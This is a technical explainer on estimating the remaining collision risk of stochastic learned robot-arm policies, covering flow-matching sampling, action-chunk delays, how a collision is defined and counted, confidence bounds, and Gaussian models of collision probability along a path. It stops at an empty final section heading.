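# Estimating the Remaining Collision Risk of Stochastic Learned Policies on Robot Arms

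## What a stochastic policy is and where its errors come from

A robot policy is a program that turns camera images, the robot's joint readings and often a written instruction into motion commands. Engineers once wrote these programs by hand, but learned policies get their behaviour from data. Many learned policies now used on robot arms are stochastic, which means they draw each action at random from a learned distribution, so the same starting scene can lead to different motions. An arm under such a policy can finish its task hundreds of times and still hit something on the next attempt. Its remaining collision risk is the probability, per attempt or per hour, that it makes unwanted contact even with all safety measures in place.

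Consider an arm that carries parts past a fixed post 60 times an hour. Its operator wants at most one collision in 10,000 episodes. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting scene to success, failure or timeout. Running day and night, the arm completes 10,000 episodes in just under a week.

### How a policy learns

Most current arm policies are first trained to imitate people. A person steers the robot through the task, often by moving a second arm that the robot copies, while a computer records images, joint positions and commands. A neural network then learns to output the commands the person gave in each recorded situation. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) recorded 225 such demonstrations of one pick-and-place task, each about 17 seconds long, and trained four widely used policies on subsets of them. One of the four, ACT, succeeded in 1 of 40 episodes when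 trained on 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 when trained on 100.

In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task itself, a reward scores the result, and training makes the better-scoring actions more likely. The company Physical Intelligence used this method on π\*0.6, which it presented in November 2025, to raise success rate and throughput on real tasks. Neither imitation nor reinforcement learning rules out collisions, because the first trains the policy to resemble the demonstrations and the second trains it to increase the reward. If a light graze against the post doesn't change the reward, reinforcement learning does nothing to remove it.

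π\*0.6 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Its successor π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, of which 860 million form an "action expert" that produces the motion. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, combined both ways of learning: they trained the model on human demonstrations, on failed episodes and on recordings from the reinforcement learning of π\*0.6. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 is another current VLA, and according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* it can control machines from tabletop arms to humanoids.

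### How random noise becomes a motion

These policies usually output an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the network produces at once. The robot executes the chunk before the next inference, which is one run of the network on new observations. A chunk is a table of numbers with a row for each time step and a column for each joint or gripper command. Most current policies generate this table by diffusion or flow matching, both of which start from random numbers.

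Generative policies start from random numbers because demonstrations differ. If half the demonstrators carried a part to the left of a post and half to the right, a network that learned their average would steer toward the post. A generative policy can turn some tables of random numbers into the left-hand route and others into the right-hand one.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, set out the usual recipe for flow matching. Training takes a demonstrated chunk Â and a table ε of Gaussian noise (independent random numbers from a bell curve) and mixes them:

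A(τ) = τ ε + (1 − τ) Â

At τ = 1 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 0 it is the demonstrated motion. Given the mixture, the observation and τ, the network learns to output the difference ε − Â, the "velocity" at which the mixture changes as τ grows. To produce a new chunk, the policy runs the process backwards:

1. It reads the cameras and joints.
2. It fills the table with fresh Gaussian noise. For the VLA π0, with 50 time steps and 32 numbers in each, that takes 1,600 random numbers.
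3. The network computes the velocity v for the present table, and the program subtracts v/N from the table and 1/N from τ.
4. The program repeats the third step N times, until τ reaches 0. A typical N is 10; π0.7 uses 5.
5. The robot executes the first rows of the finished table.

In a diffusion policy, the network learns to predict the noise in a corrupted chunk of actions, and sampling removes that noise in stages. The DDPM sampler adds fresh noise along the way, but DDIM, the more common choice in robotics, does not, so the initial noise is the policy's only source of randomness (Patil, Biza and colleagues, 2026, *You've Got a Golden Ticket*). *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) starts from recently executed actions instead of Gaussian noise. Because designs differ, a risk estimate for a particular policy should start by identifying where random numbers enter it.

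The choice of noise can greatly affect how often a policy succeeds. Patil and colleagues took trained policies and replaced the fresh noise drawn at each inference with one constant table of noise values. On a real arm picking up a block, ordinary sampling succeeded in 80% of episodes. With the same network, the best constant table they found succeeded in 49 of 50 test episodes, and another succeeded in only 2 of 50. Ordinary sampling mixes many draws within an episode, so it will rarely behave as consistently as either extreme. They also tested a simulated obstacle course, which is more directly relevant to collisions. The demonstrations followed two groups of routes, but the trained policy also produced routes that belonged to neither.

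The finished chunk is only a list of targets. On the π0.7 robots, a simple PD (proportional-derivative) controller moves the joints toward these targets. It drives each joint harder the further the joint is from its target, and damps the motion to prevent overshoot.

### What the robot cannot react to between inferences

If a policy takes in new images 10 times a second and the arm moves at 0.5 m/s, the arm travels 50 mm between images. Many current systems take in images less often. π0.7 produces 50 steps at a time, of which the robot executes 15 or 25. On most of its robots, which run at 50 steps a second, that takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. On the UR5e, an industrial arm that runs at 20 steps a second, 25 steps take 1.25 seconds, in which the arm would travel 625 mm at 0.5 m/s.

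Roboticists call this open-loop execution. The joint controller still uses the joint sensors to correct the joints, but images recorded during the chunk don't change the targets. *πR²* (2026) names this as the weakness of chunks in dynamic tasks. The problem is milder with a fixed post, but the part can still slip in the gripper and stick out 20 mm further than in the last image the policy used. The arm will then continue along a path that suited the old grip.

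Computing time adds to the gap. Lu and colleagues calculate how long a robot takes to respond to a sudden event if each chunk takes time L to compute and time E to execute. If the arm waits while the network computes, the response time ranges from L to 2L + E, with an average of 1.5L + 0.5E. If the network computes the next chunk while the arm executes the current one, the range is L to L + E and the average is L + 0.5E. In Cowling's tests of the VLA π0.5, the arm waited about 0.17 seconds for each chunk and then executed 50 steps at roughly 30 a second. The formulas for a waiting arm give an average response time of 1.1 seconds and a maximum of 2.0 seconds. Computing in parallel would have cut the average by less than a tenth of a second, because most of the delay comes from executing the chunk.

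Executing more steps of each chunk before replanning lowers reliability in practice. In *Denoising Tells When to Replan*, Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 on a real arm with either 15 or 40 steps per chunk. The success rate with 40 steps was 53% for placing a cube, down from 80% with 15 steps, and 23% for moving test tubes, down from 43%. These figures count failures of every kind, so they are only weak evidence about collisions.

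Executing very little of each chunk before the next inference can also cause errors, because each inference is a new random draw. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, warns that a robot may collide with its surroundings if successive draws conflict, as when one chunk heads left of the post and the next heads right. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to average overlapping chunks to reduce jitter. Averaging works for small disagreements, but the average of a left-hand and a right-hand route leads into the post. Even chunks that agree on the route do not join perfectly. Cowling measured a median step of 1.9° in the commanded joint angles between consecutive chunks of π0.5, which would shift a point half a metre from the joint by about 17 mm.

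### Five sources of variation

The table lists five reasons why two episodes can end differently, including sampling noise. It also shows which of them disappear on a physical arm when the policy uses a fixed random seed, the starting value from which a computer generates its random numbers.

| Source | Example at the post | With a fixed seed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise of the policy | One draw passes the post at 60 mm, another at 15 mm | Disappears |
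| Variation between scenes | The part lies rotated in its tray and sticks out of the gripper | Remains |
| Perception error | Glare hides the edge of the post | Remains |
| Tracking error and delay | A joint lags behind its target in a fast turn | Remains |
| Systematic error in what the policy learned | The arm always cuts the corner, because the demonstrators did | Remains |

Runs are easier to repeat in a simulator than on hardware, because the simulator's scenes and sensor noise also come from seeded generators, but the repetition is still not perfect. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) reports 293 replays of simulated episodes with nothing changed, of which 283 matched the original bit for bit and 290 had the same outcome on every instruction. On hardware, no seed controls the camera sensor, the gears or the exact time a chunk arrives.

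Current policies are sensitive to changes in the scene. Agia lists object position, lighting and the wording of the instruction among the things that can make a VLA fail. In Cowling's experiments, five versions of a diffusion policy started moving in 16 of 50 episodes under bright light and in 2 of 50 under dim light. Lighting is part of the scene, and the misreading it causes is perception error. Scene variation and perception error are hard to separate in a VLA, which goes from image to action without outputting an estimate of the post's position.

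Delay produces errors even when perception and control work well. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *LAGO Policy* that when the network computes while the robot is moving, each action chunk is based on observations from before the inference, and the robot and the scene have moved since then. Ai and colleagues prepared π0.7 for this by simulating delays of up to 240 milliseconds in training. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 120 mm in that time.

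Systematic error is the most dangerous of the five because it repeats. In Cowling's demonstrations, the operator waited a median of 2.8 seconds before moving. A diffusion policy trained on them failed to start in 106 of 110 episodes; after Cowling cut the idle opening from the recordings, it failed to start in 15 of 150. The policy had apparently learned to stay at the starting position. A similar flaw near an obstacle would bring the arm too close every time. Shi and colleagues describe a general form of this error: most generative policies imitate demonstrations without explicitly modeling which motions avoid collisions, so they can produce a path straight through a new obstacle.

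A single collision is rarely enough to identify its cause. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The miss alone does not show whether the position estimate was out of date, the grasp was unsuitable or the motion was late.

### Why a deterministic policy still has a collision probability

The chance of a collision in scene s is q(s), counting everything that can vary once the scene is set. The collision probability p is the average of q(s) over the operating distribution, which is the mix of scenes the robot will meet in use. If the policy and the arm were both perfectly repeatable, every q(s) would be 0 or 1, and p would be the share of scenes that end in a collision.

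Suppose the part sits badly in the gripper once in 5,000 episodes, and a deterministic policy strikes the post every time this happens and never otherwise. Its collision probability is 1 in 5,000, twice the operator's limit. A stochastic policy that strikes the post with probability 1 in 5,000 in every scene has the same collision probability. The two policies need different tests, because 10,000 runs with one well-placed part would probably produce a collision with the stochastic policy but never with the deterministic one.

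Hardware results support this. With their best constant noise, Patil and colleagues still saw the real arm fail in 12% of test episodes when assembling a piston and in 32% when picking up a banana. Cowling's repeat tests show how much outcomes can vary within a scene. In each of twelve comparisons, he ran the same trained policy twice on the same ten object placements, and the outcome changed for 40 of the 120 placements. He would have expected 44 changes if placement had no effect. An operator put the objects back by hand each time, so sampling noise may not explain all of the changes, and the tests measured task success, not collision.

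### True rate, observed rate and upper confidence bound

The true collision rate, p, is the share of episodes that would end in a collision if a given policy and arm ran forever on a given operating distribution. Nobody can observe p directly, but trials give an observed rate, the number of collisions divided by the number of episodes, which varies from one batch of trials to the next. ACT succeeded in 37 of 40 episodes, an observed failure rate of 7.5%, but Cowling's 95% interval for the success rate runs from 80% to 97%, so the true failure rate could be near 20%.

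The difference is clearer at low rates. Suppose the arm passes the post 1,000 times without a collision, so the observed rate is zero. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, as the operator wants, this would happen about 90% of the time. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, ten times too high, it would still happen about 37% of the time.

An upper confidence bound is a more cautious estimate of the collision rate, computed by a method whose result falls below the true rate in no more than a stated share of repeated experiments, such as 5%. For 1,000 episodes without a collision, the 95% bound is about 3 in 1,000, thirty times the operator's limit. The 95% describes how often the method works over many experiments, not the probability that this arm is safe. The bound also accounts only for chance variation in the trials. If the parts sat neatly in their trays during testing but don't in production,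 it doesn't bound the production collision rate.

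## Stating which collisions count, how often and under what conditions

The operator wants at most one collision in 10,000 episodes. Two engineers could test the same arm against that limit and reach opposite conclusions if only one counts light grazes, or if one tests with neatly placed parts and the other with parts as they arrive. A risk statement is testable only if it specifies what counts as a collision, which parts of the robot it covers, the unit and the operating distribution.

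### The event

An operator can define a collision as any touch, contact above a set force, contact that moves an object, or contact that harms a person. The table shows which contacts with a post bolted to the floor would count under each definition.

| Event | Recorded at the post | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Any touch | Every graze and every strike | How hard the contact was |
| Contact above a set force | Strikes hard enough to matter for damage | Light grazes, even if they scratch the part |
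| Displacement of an object | Almost nothing, because the post doesn't move | Nearly every strike |
| Harm to a person | Nothing, unless someone is within reach | Damage to the arm, the part or the post |

Every event in the table involves a touch, so a limit on the rate of touches also limits the rate of the other events, provided it covers people as well as objects. A limit on the other events does not limit touches, since an arm that never presses hard on the post may still scratch a part every hour. However, an arm can fail a test that counts touches by harmlessly brushing a rubber bumper. Suppose the parts here have a finished surface that a graze would spoil. The event is then any touch of the post, however light or short.

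Simulated benchmarks, where the obstacles are loose objects on a table, often count a collision when an obstacle is displaced. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety filter on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with added obstacles. SafeLIBERO's original criterion was a displacement of 1 mm. A bolted post barely moves when hit, so the same criterion would give a collision rate near zero for almost any policy.

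### Which parts of the robot, and which contacts it needs

The elbow, or a long part held in the gripper, can hit the post while the gripper itself is well clear of it, so the statement for the post covers the whole moving arm, the gripper and the part it carries. When Wilkinson and colleagues left the held object out of the geometry that their filter protected, the share of episodes with a collision rose from 9% to 23%.

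A rule against all contact would fail every successful episode, because the gripper has to touch the part, and the part touches its tray at the start and its destination at the end. The statement therefore needs a list of allowed contacts. The list should name pairs of objects, because the part may touch the tray but the robot's elbow may not.

Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, give a detailed list of this kind for simulated household tasks. Their program examines every contact in which the robot (except its base) or the object it holds touches something else. It allows these pairs, among others:

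- the robot and the object it has to handle
- the robot and the fixture it has to operate, including handles and buttons
- the held object and the surface it lay on when the robot grasped it
- the held object and the place where it should go

All other contact is forbidden, including contact with objects that play no part in the task. The program ignores any contact present in the first frame until that contact has been absent for at least one frame, so it doesn't flag an object that starts out leaning on a wall.

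A physical system has to make the same distinction from camera images. On a real arm, Wilkinson and colleagues used an object detector to draw boxes around the object to pick up and the place to put it, then removed the boxed regions from the obstacle map so that the filter would let the gripper enter them. Any obstacle inside those regions would also disappear from the map. The post needs no exception because nothing should ever touch it. Ramming the tray with the gripper would need a separate limit, because the operator's limit doesn't cover it.

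### Episodes, hours and time steps

The episode is the natural unit for testing a policy, because each one starts from a new scene. People who plan production or maintenance usually think in hours. At 60 episodes an hour, the target converts as follows:

60 × 1/10,000 = 0.006 collisions an hour, or one every 167 hours on average

That is about 53 collisions in a year of continuous running. The interval is an average. If the rate is exactly this and episodes are independent, the chance of at least one collision in any given 167 hours is 63%. Machinery standards also use hours, but they count dangerous failures of a safety function, not all of which end in a collision.

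The conversion assumes a constant pace. If the arm slows to 30 episodes an hour, the hourly rate halves even though the policy is no safer. The conversion also assumes that the arm can hit the post only during episodes. If the arm can also hit it while returning to its home position, or while a technician resets the cell, the actual hourly rate is higher than the converted one.

The operator's target concerns episodes with at least one touch, but an episode can also contain several. Huang and colleagues found that on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, policies broke the contact rule 3.1 to 4.5 times on average in episodes where they broke it at all. If each bad episode at the post had four touches, 0.006 bad episodes an hour would mean 0.024 touches an hour.

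Collisions may also come in clusters. Suppose a tray occasionally gets knocked out of place, and the arm hits the post in 1% of the next 500 episodes before somebody straightens the tray. Each incident causes five collisions on average, so one incident every 833 hours gives the same long-run rate of 0.006 collisions an hour. But about four weeks in five would pass without a collision, compared with fewer than two in five if collisions were independent, so an operator who saw no collisions in a week would learn much less about the long-run rate.

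Time steps are a poor unit for this purpose. An arm that receives 50 commands a second gets 1,000 of them in a 20-second episode, so the target would become 1 in 10 million per step. But nearly all of the risk lies in the few steps when the arm is beside the post. A touch that lasts one second also fills 50 steps, so a count of steps in contact mainly measures how long contacts last.

A more useful small unit is the opportunity, here one pass of the post. If the arm passes the post twice per episode, once carrying the part and once returning empty, a limit of 1 in 10,000 per episode allows about 1 in 20,000 per pass on average. A rate per pass is easier to apply to a job with more passes. Huang and colleagues use a similar unit, the triggered event, which is any situation that brings a safety rule into play, such as the start of a grasp. Between the shortest and the longest RoboCasa365 tasks,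 the share of episodes that broke at least one rule rose from 12% to 60%, and violations per triggered event rose from about 0.03 to 0.075. The longer tasks had more opportunities for violations and a higher risk at each one.

### The mix of scenes and the formula for risk

The last choice is the operating distribution. Let w(s) be the share of scene s in it, and p(s) the collision probability when scene s is repeated (written q(s) above). The residual collision risk R, written p above, is then

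R = Σ w(s) p(s)

with the sum over all scenes. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, define the risk of task failure in the same way, as the average over starting scenarios of the failure probability in each.

The weights given to the conditions can determine whether an arm passes. Suppose the arm hits the post in 1 of 250 episodes when the part lies rotated in its tray and in 1 of 50,000 when it lies straight. If 2% of parts arrive rotated, R is 0.02 × 1/250 + 0.98 × 1/50,000, which is almost exactly 1 in 10,000. If a new supplier's trays raise the share of rotated parts to 4%, R rises to about 1.8 in 10,000, even though the policy and the arm have not changed.

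Testers often choose a mix of scenes that suits their own purposes. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues, 2026) has laboratories build shelf arrangements from a random generator, so that no team can tune its robot to a known test set. A seed fixes each arrangement, and every seed is equally likely. This is fair for comparing robots, but there is no reason to expect a factory's scenes to occur equally often. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) drew scenes from the simulator RoboTwin and kept only those that passed a check with an expert planner. Such a rule removes scenes that may be too hard for any policy. In a collision estimate, it could also remove the scenes with the highest p(s), which is justified only if the factory rejects the same scenes before the arm moves.

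R also applies only to one trained network. Cowling retrained the same policies on the same demonstrations with different random seeds and found diffusion policy the least repeatable, both between training seeds and between repeat runs of one network. A retrained copy therefore needs its own estimate, and so does an arm with a new speed limit or a different gripper.

These choices turn the operator's wish into a testable claim: the arm, the gripper or the carried part has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of touching the post at least once in an episode, over the parts, trays and lighting of normal production, with this version of the policy and all safety measures active.

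### Two policies with the same risk

The deterministic and stochastic policies compared earlier had the same R but needed different tests. For example, suppose policy A collides with probability 1% in every scene, while policy B always collides in 1% of scenes and never in the rest. Both have R = 1%. If we pick one scene at random and run each policy in it 100 times, policy A collides at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For policy B the probability is 1%, the chance of picking a scene where it always collides.

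The difference affects how to spend a test budget. Gläßer and colleagues derive the variance of an average score from K scenes with J attempts in each. For one task per scene it is

variance = (variance between scenes + variance within scenes / J) / K

Running more attempts per scene shrinks only the second term. With 10,000 episodes spread over 100 scenes, the standard error of the estimated collision rate is 0.1 percentage points for policy A and 1 percentage point for policy B, which is as large as the rate itself. With one attempt in each of 10,000 different scenes, the standard error is 0.1 points for both. For estimating R, new scenes are therefore at least as good as repeats. Repeats help show whether a policy is more like A or B, and so which repair to try.

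Policy A can improve by choosing better among its own random draws, because a harmless motion is available in every scene. Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a system that makes this kind of choice in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*. Their robot samples 100 action chunks and keeps five that differ clearly. A video model then predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model picks the best. When a real arm had to stack a cup on a block, successes rose from 23 to 32 out of 50. The video predictions took about 25 seconds per decision on eight large GPUs, which is far too long for an arm that has one minute per episode.

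If sampling noise was the only source of variation in policy A, fixing the random seed turns A into a policy like B. R is still 1% when averaged over all possible seeds. A particular seed may have a lower or higher R, and the only way to find out is to test it over many scenes.

If policy B samples again in a bad scene, it collides again. Useful repairs include a tray that holds parts straight, a camera check that rejects rotated parts before the arm moves, and more demonstrations of the scenes that fail. He et al. automate the step of recognising bad scenes. A small network scores the starting scene, and high-scoring scenes go to a second policy trained with an emphasis on difficult ones. On two simulated VLA benchmarks, the combination reduced task failures by 8% to 25%. However, the network needed the simulator's exact record of the scene, which a camera in a factory can't supply.

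### What happens when a scene is repeated

Real policies lie between A and B, and most of the evidence concerns task success, not collisions. In Cowling's retests, a third of the object placements changed outcome on a second try, which looks more like policy A. Sudhakar and colleagues also obtained both successes and failures from the same starting conditions. They calculated that an ideal selector, which always picks the best of several sampled rollouts, would raise success from 31% to 48%.

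That rise shows that sampling noise matters, but policy A would produce a larger one. If every start had the same 31% chance of success, the better of even two independent attempts would succeed 52% of the time. The ideal selector chose from at least two rollouts and reached 48%, so some starts must have been much harder than others.

Zhang and colleagues looked for sharp changes in success rate between neighbouring simulated scenes. They moved, turned or resized one object and ran the policy ten times under each condition. Moving a cup by 4 cm cut success from 100% to 0%, and turning a book by 10° cut it from 100% to 70%. In RoboTwin, the difference in success rate between neighbouring conditions changed by only 0.5 to 2 percentage points on average between two independent batches of runs. If each run had an even chance of success, batches of ten would vary far more than that, so most of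 these conditions probably led to the same outcome almost every time, as with policy B. However, Zhang and colleagues had selected pairs of conditions with a drop of at least 30 points, so the results show that such sharp changes exist but not how common they are.

For the arm at the post, an edge like this would mean that p(s) can jump from nearly 0 to nearly 1 when a part's position changes by a few centimetres. A test that repeats a few standard placements could miss the region where p(s) is high.

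Repeating a scene exactly is hard even in simulation. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) reran a published policy with its published seeds on simulated household tasks, and the scores differed from the published ones by more than 27% on three tasks. The suspected cause is that the simulator renders lighting and shadows slightly differently each time. CALVIN-MAX's replays, however, nearly always had the same outcome. A tester should rerun the simulator with every seed fixed and see how much still varies before attributing a change of outcome to sampling noise.

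### Contacts that did not happen

A simulator's list of contacts can overcount collisions, because physics engines usually compute contact between simplified shapes, which can be larger than the objects they represent. Wilkinson and colleagues found that MuJoCo, the engine behind SafeLIBERO, recorded contacts between objects that were visibly apart. Counting a collision as real if the visible surfaces overlapped, they found that 89% of the recorded collisions were real for the policy without the safety filter, but only 41% were real with the filter on.

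The gap between those two figures matters more than either one. The filter prevents real collisions but not contact with the invisible margin, so false contacts make up a larger share of what remains. If the bare and the filtered policy each had 100 recorded collisions, their raw counts would be equal, even though 89 of the bare policy's collisions and only 41 of the filtered policy's would be real. The margin can also cause real collisions, because the simulated contact pushes the arm off its path, sometimes into the obstacle.

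Wilkinson and colleagues therefore counted a collision only if the visible surfaces overlapped, or if an obstacle moved although the engine had recorded no contact. The second case made up fewer than one in ten of the collisions counted. With the old 1 mm criterion, all the statistically clear differences between methods stayed the same, but the leading method changed in two close comparisons.

When the true collision rate is very low, even a few false contacts would make up most of the estimate. If a simulator reported one false contact with the post per 1,000 episodes and the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the measured rate would be about 11 in 10,000. Someone has to check each recorded contact against the visible geometry, which is feasible when there are only a few dozen.

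### Turning safety into rules checked over time

Whether a contact counts can depend on what happened before it, or on how long it lasts. SafeManip handles this with rules in linear temporal logic over finite traces, a notation for statements about a sequence of events that ends. The symbol □ means "always", ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", → means "implies" and U means "until". The basic contact rule is

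□ ¬(Collision ∨ BadContact)

Another rule says that once the robot has grasped an object, the grasp must stay stable until it releases the object:

□ (Grasped → (StableGrasp U Released))

This one matters at the post too, because the part can slip in the gripper. The check runs in five steps:

1. Twenty times per simulated second, a program reads positions, speeds and contacts from the simulator.
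2. It turns them into statements that are true or false at that moment, such as "the gripper holds the part".
3. A small state machine, generated from the rule, moves to a new state according to which statements are true.
4. If it reaches a state from which the rule can no longer hold, the program records a violation.
5. When a recovery condition becomes true, such as the end of the contact, the machine resets and can record another violation.

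Small details of a rule change how many episodes count as failures. Under a literal reading of the grasp rule, an episode fails if it ends while the robot is still holding the object safely, because the robot never released it. Huang and colleagues had to add that a grasp that stays stable until the episode ends also satisfies the rule.

SafeManip's contact rule sets no minimum force, but it counts forbidden contact only if it lasts more than 20 consecutive frames, or one second. Huang and colleagues set this tolerance at the 90th percentile of the contact durations they measured, so about nine in ten of those contacts were too short to count. An arm that clips the edge of the post at 0.5 m/s and carries on may touch it for less than a tenth of a second, which is also too short. To count every touch, the operator would have to set the tolerance to zero and filter out false contacts some other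 way.

Huang and colleagues tested the program for false alarms by running it on recordings of successful human demonstrations. On RoboCasa365, it found violations in 0.73% of the rule checks, compared with 6.6% for the learned policies. A human reviewer confirmed all 81 violations the program had found in the demonstrations, which is good evidence that its alarms are real. The reviewer also agreed with 19 checks that had found no violation, but 19 is too few to rule out missed violations. Even if they were a random sample, up to 15% of such results could be wrong at 95% confidence.

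The results also show why a success rate can't substitute for a collision rate. Depending on the policy, 29% to 42% of RoboCasa365 episodes broke at least one rule, and some of those episodes were successful. In a separate comparison of three ways to train the same model, the success rate ranged from 17.8% to 54.7%, while violations per triggered event stayed between 0.049 and 0.055.

On a physical arm, contacts must be sensed, because no program can read a list of them from memory. Huang and colleagues note that their rules would need contact and force sensors, as well as estimates of each object's position, and that errors in these measurements would make the rules less reliable. Detecting collisions with a fixed post is simpler, because a sensor on the post can register touches without identifying anything else in the scene. The definition of a collision then depends partly on the lightest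 touch the sensor can detect.

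## How collision probability depends on distance to the obstacle

An engineer can gain perhaps 10 mm of clearance from the post by moving the tray or recording new demonstrations that take a wider turn. This could cut the collision rate by a factor of two or a thousand, depending on how much the arm's path varies from pass to pass and how often the variation is extreme.

### The chance of contact at one moment

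Let d be the clearance when the arm, the part and the post are all exactly where they should be. In practice the arm is off by a sideways error X, counted as positive toward the post, and it makes contact when X is at least d. If X has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then

P(contact) = P(X ≥ d) = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Only the ratio of clearance to σ matters.

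| Clearance d | Chance of contact, σ = 5 mm | Chance of contact, σ = 10 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 2.3% | 16% |
| 15 mm | 0.13% | 6.7% |
| 20 mm | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 25 mm | 0.00003% | 0.6% |

With σ = 5 mm, increasing the distance to the obstacle from 15 to 20 mm cuts the collision risk by a factor of about 40. Doubling σ at 20 mm raises the risk about 700-fold. Even a 10% error in σ matters, because at 20 mm the risk for σ = 5.5 mm is more than four times the risk for σ = 5 mm.

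The variances of independent errors add, so tracking and perception errors with standard deviations of 3 mm and 4 mm give σ = 5 mm. Uncertainty about the position of the post adds to σ in the same way. A systematic error reduces the clearance d, so an arm that always passes b millimetres closer to the post than planned has a collision probability of Φ(−(d − b)/σ). With b = 5 mm, a nominal clearance of 20 mm is effectively 15 mm.

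For a single moment, the operator's limit of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to 3.72σ, or 18.6 mm when σ is 5 mm.

### From one moment to a whole pass

The limit applies to a whole episode, though, which contains many time steps. Suppose the arm stays a steady 20 mm from the post for half a second, with σ = 5 mm and 50 time steps a second. The chance of contact at each of the 25 steps is 0.32 in 10,000. The chance of at least one contact is at most the sum over the steps, which is 7.9 in 10,000.

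That upper bound is loose because errors at neighbouring steps tend to be correlated. If the part has slipped 20 mm toward the post, it may touch the post at all 25 steps, and the sum counts that one collision 25 times. The sum also depends on the step length. At 1,000 steps a second, it comes to 158 in 10,000 for the same motion. If the steps are too far apart, the sum misses collisions between them and may fall below the true probability, as Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023) point out in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*.

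Treating the steps as independent has the same problem. The formula becomes 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance of contact at step i and Π means the product over all steps. For small probabilities, the result is almost the same as the sum. As the steps get shorter, it tends to 1 for every path.

A better estimate needs a model of how the error changes during the pass. If the error is constant, as when a part sits crookedly in the gripper, the whole pass is no riskier than a single moment. If the error is a random walk without drift that starts at zero and has standard deviation σ at the end of the pass, the chance of touching the post at any time is 2Φ(−d/σ). This follows from the reflection principle. A walk that reaches the post's surface is equally likely to end on either side of it, so the chance of touching the post is twice the chance of ending past its surface.

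Errors that swing back and forth call for level crossings. For a smooth Gaussian error whose statistics stay the same over time, Rice's formula gives the average number of times per second that the error rises through d:

ν = (σ′ / 2πσ) exp(−d²/2σ²)

Here σ′ is the standard deviation of the error's rate of change. The chance of contact in a pass of length T is at most Φ(−d/σ) + νT, where the first term accounts for passes that begin in contact. This bound doesn't depend on the step length. Many learned policies jump between action chunks, which violates the smoothness assumption, so for them the formula gives only a rough estimate.

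The table shows each model's result for the half-second pass. For the swinging error, σ′ is 63 mm/s, so the error crosses zero toward the post twice a second on average.

| Model of the error | Contacts per 10,000 passes at 20 mm | Clearance needed for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant during the pass | 0.3 | 18.6 mm |
| Random walk | 0.6 | 19.5 mm |
| Smooth swings, twice a second | 3.7 | 21.6 mm |
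| Independent at each of 25 steps | 7.9 | 22.3 mm |
| Sum over 500 steps | 158 | 25.3 mm |

At 20 mm from the obstacle, the arm meets the operator's limit on collision probability under some models but not others. The models differ much less in the clearance they require than in the probability they predict, and an extra 7 mm of clearance is enough to meet the limit under all of them. This holds only if the error is Gaussian.

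### Whole bodies and uncertain obstacles

Paiola and colleagues model whole shapes instead of the two facing surfaces used so far. In one of their cases, the obstacle is a pillar whose position is fixed but uncertain. They enlarge the robot's outline by the pillar's outline, sweep the result along the path, and calculate the probability that the pillar's centre lies in the swept area, so overlapping steps aren't counted twice. For a straight pass beside the post, this probability is again Φ(−d/σ), apart from the negligible chance that the post is on the far side of the arm.

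The swept area is hard to calculate for curved paths, so Paiola and colleagues also propose a shortcut, the risk density. It adds up the probability density of the obstacle's position along the robot's centre line. Multiplying this sum by the combined radius of the two bodies gives an approximate collision probability. The shortcut suits small bodies with large position errors. Suppose the arm's centre line passes 80 mm from the centre of the post, the two radii add up to 60 mm and σ is 5 mm. The true risk is 0.3 in 10,000, but the estimate is practically zero because the density at the centre line is practically zero.

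Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2021), in *Exact and Bounded Collision Probability for Motion Planning under Gaussian Uncertainty*, enclose the robot and each obstacle in ellipsoids. They write the condition for overlap as a quadratic expression in the difference between the two positions, and calculate the probability of overlap as an infinite series. The method is exact for the ellipsoids, which are larger than the bodies inside them. They also give an upper bound that is faster to compute and uses only the mean and variance of the quadratic expression. This bound falls too slowly with distance to be useful here. With σ = 5 mm, two bodies would have to be about 100 m apart before it dropped to 1 in 10,000.

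The table lists these methods together with others that Thomas and colleagues review.

| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Enlarge the bodies by three standard deviations and check for overlap | Gaussian errors; a risk of up to about 0.13% at one moment is acceptable |
| Multiply the probability density at the robot's centre by the volume of the bodies | The bodies are small compared with the error |
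| Replace the curved collision boundary with a flat one | Gaussian errors, and a boundary that is nearly flat over the range of the error |
| Ellipsoids with an exact series | Gaussian errors, known rigid shapes, independent time steps |
| Swept area | The robot follows its path with a constant offset; the obstacle doesn't move |
| Random simulation (Monte Carlo) | A model of the error that a computer can sample, and enough samples to see rare collisions |

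The analytic methods require the size of the error as an input, and nearly all assume the error is Gaussian. A VLA outputs motions without a standard deviation for where the arm will end up, so it provides neither the size of the error nor the shape of its distribution.

### Where the Gaussian picture fails

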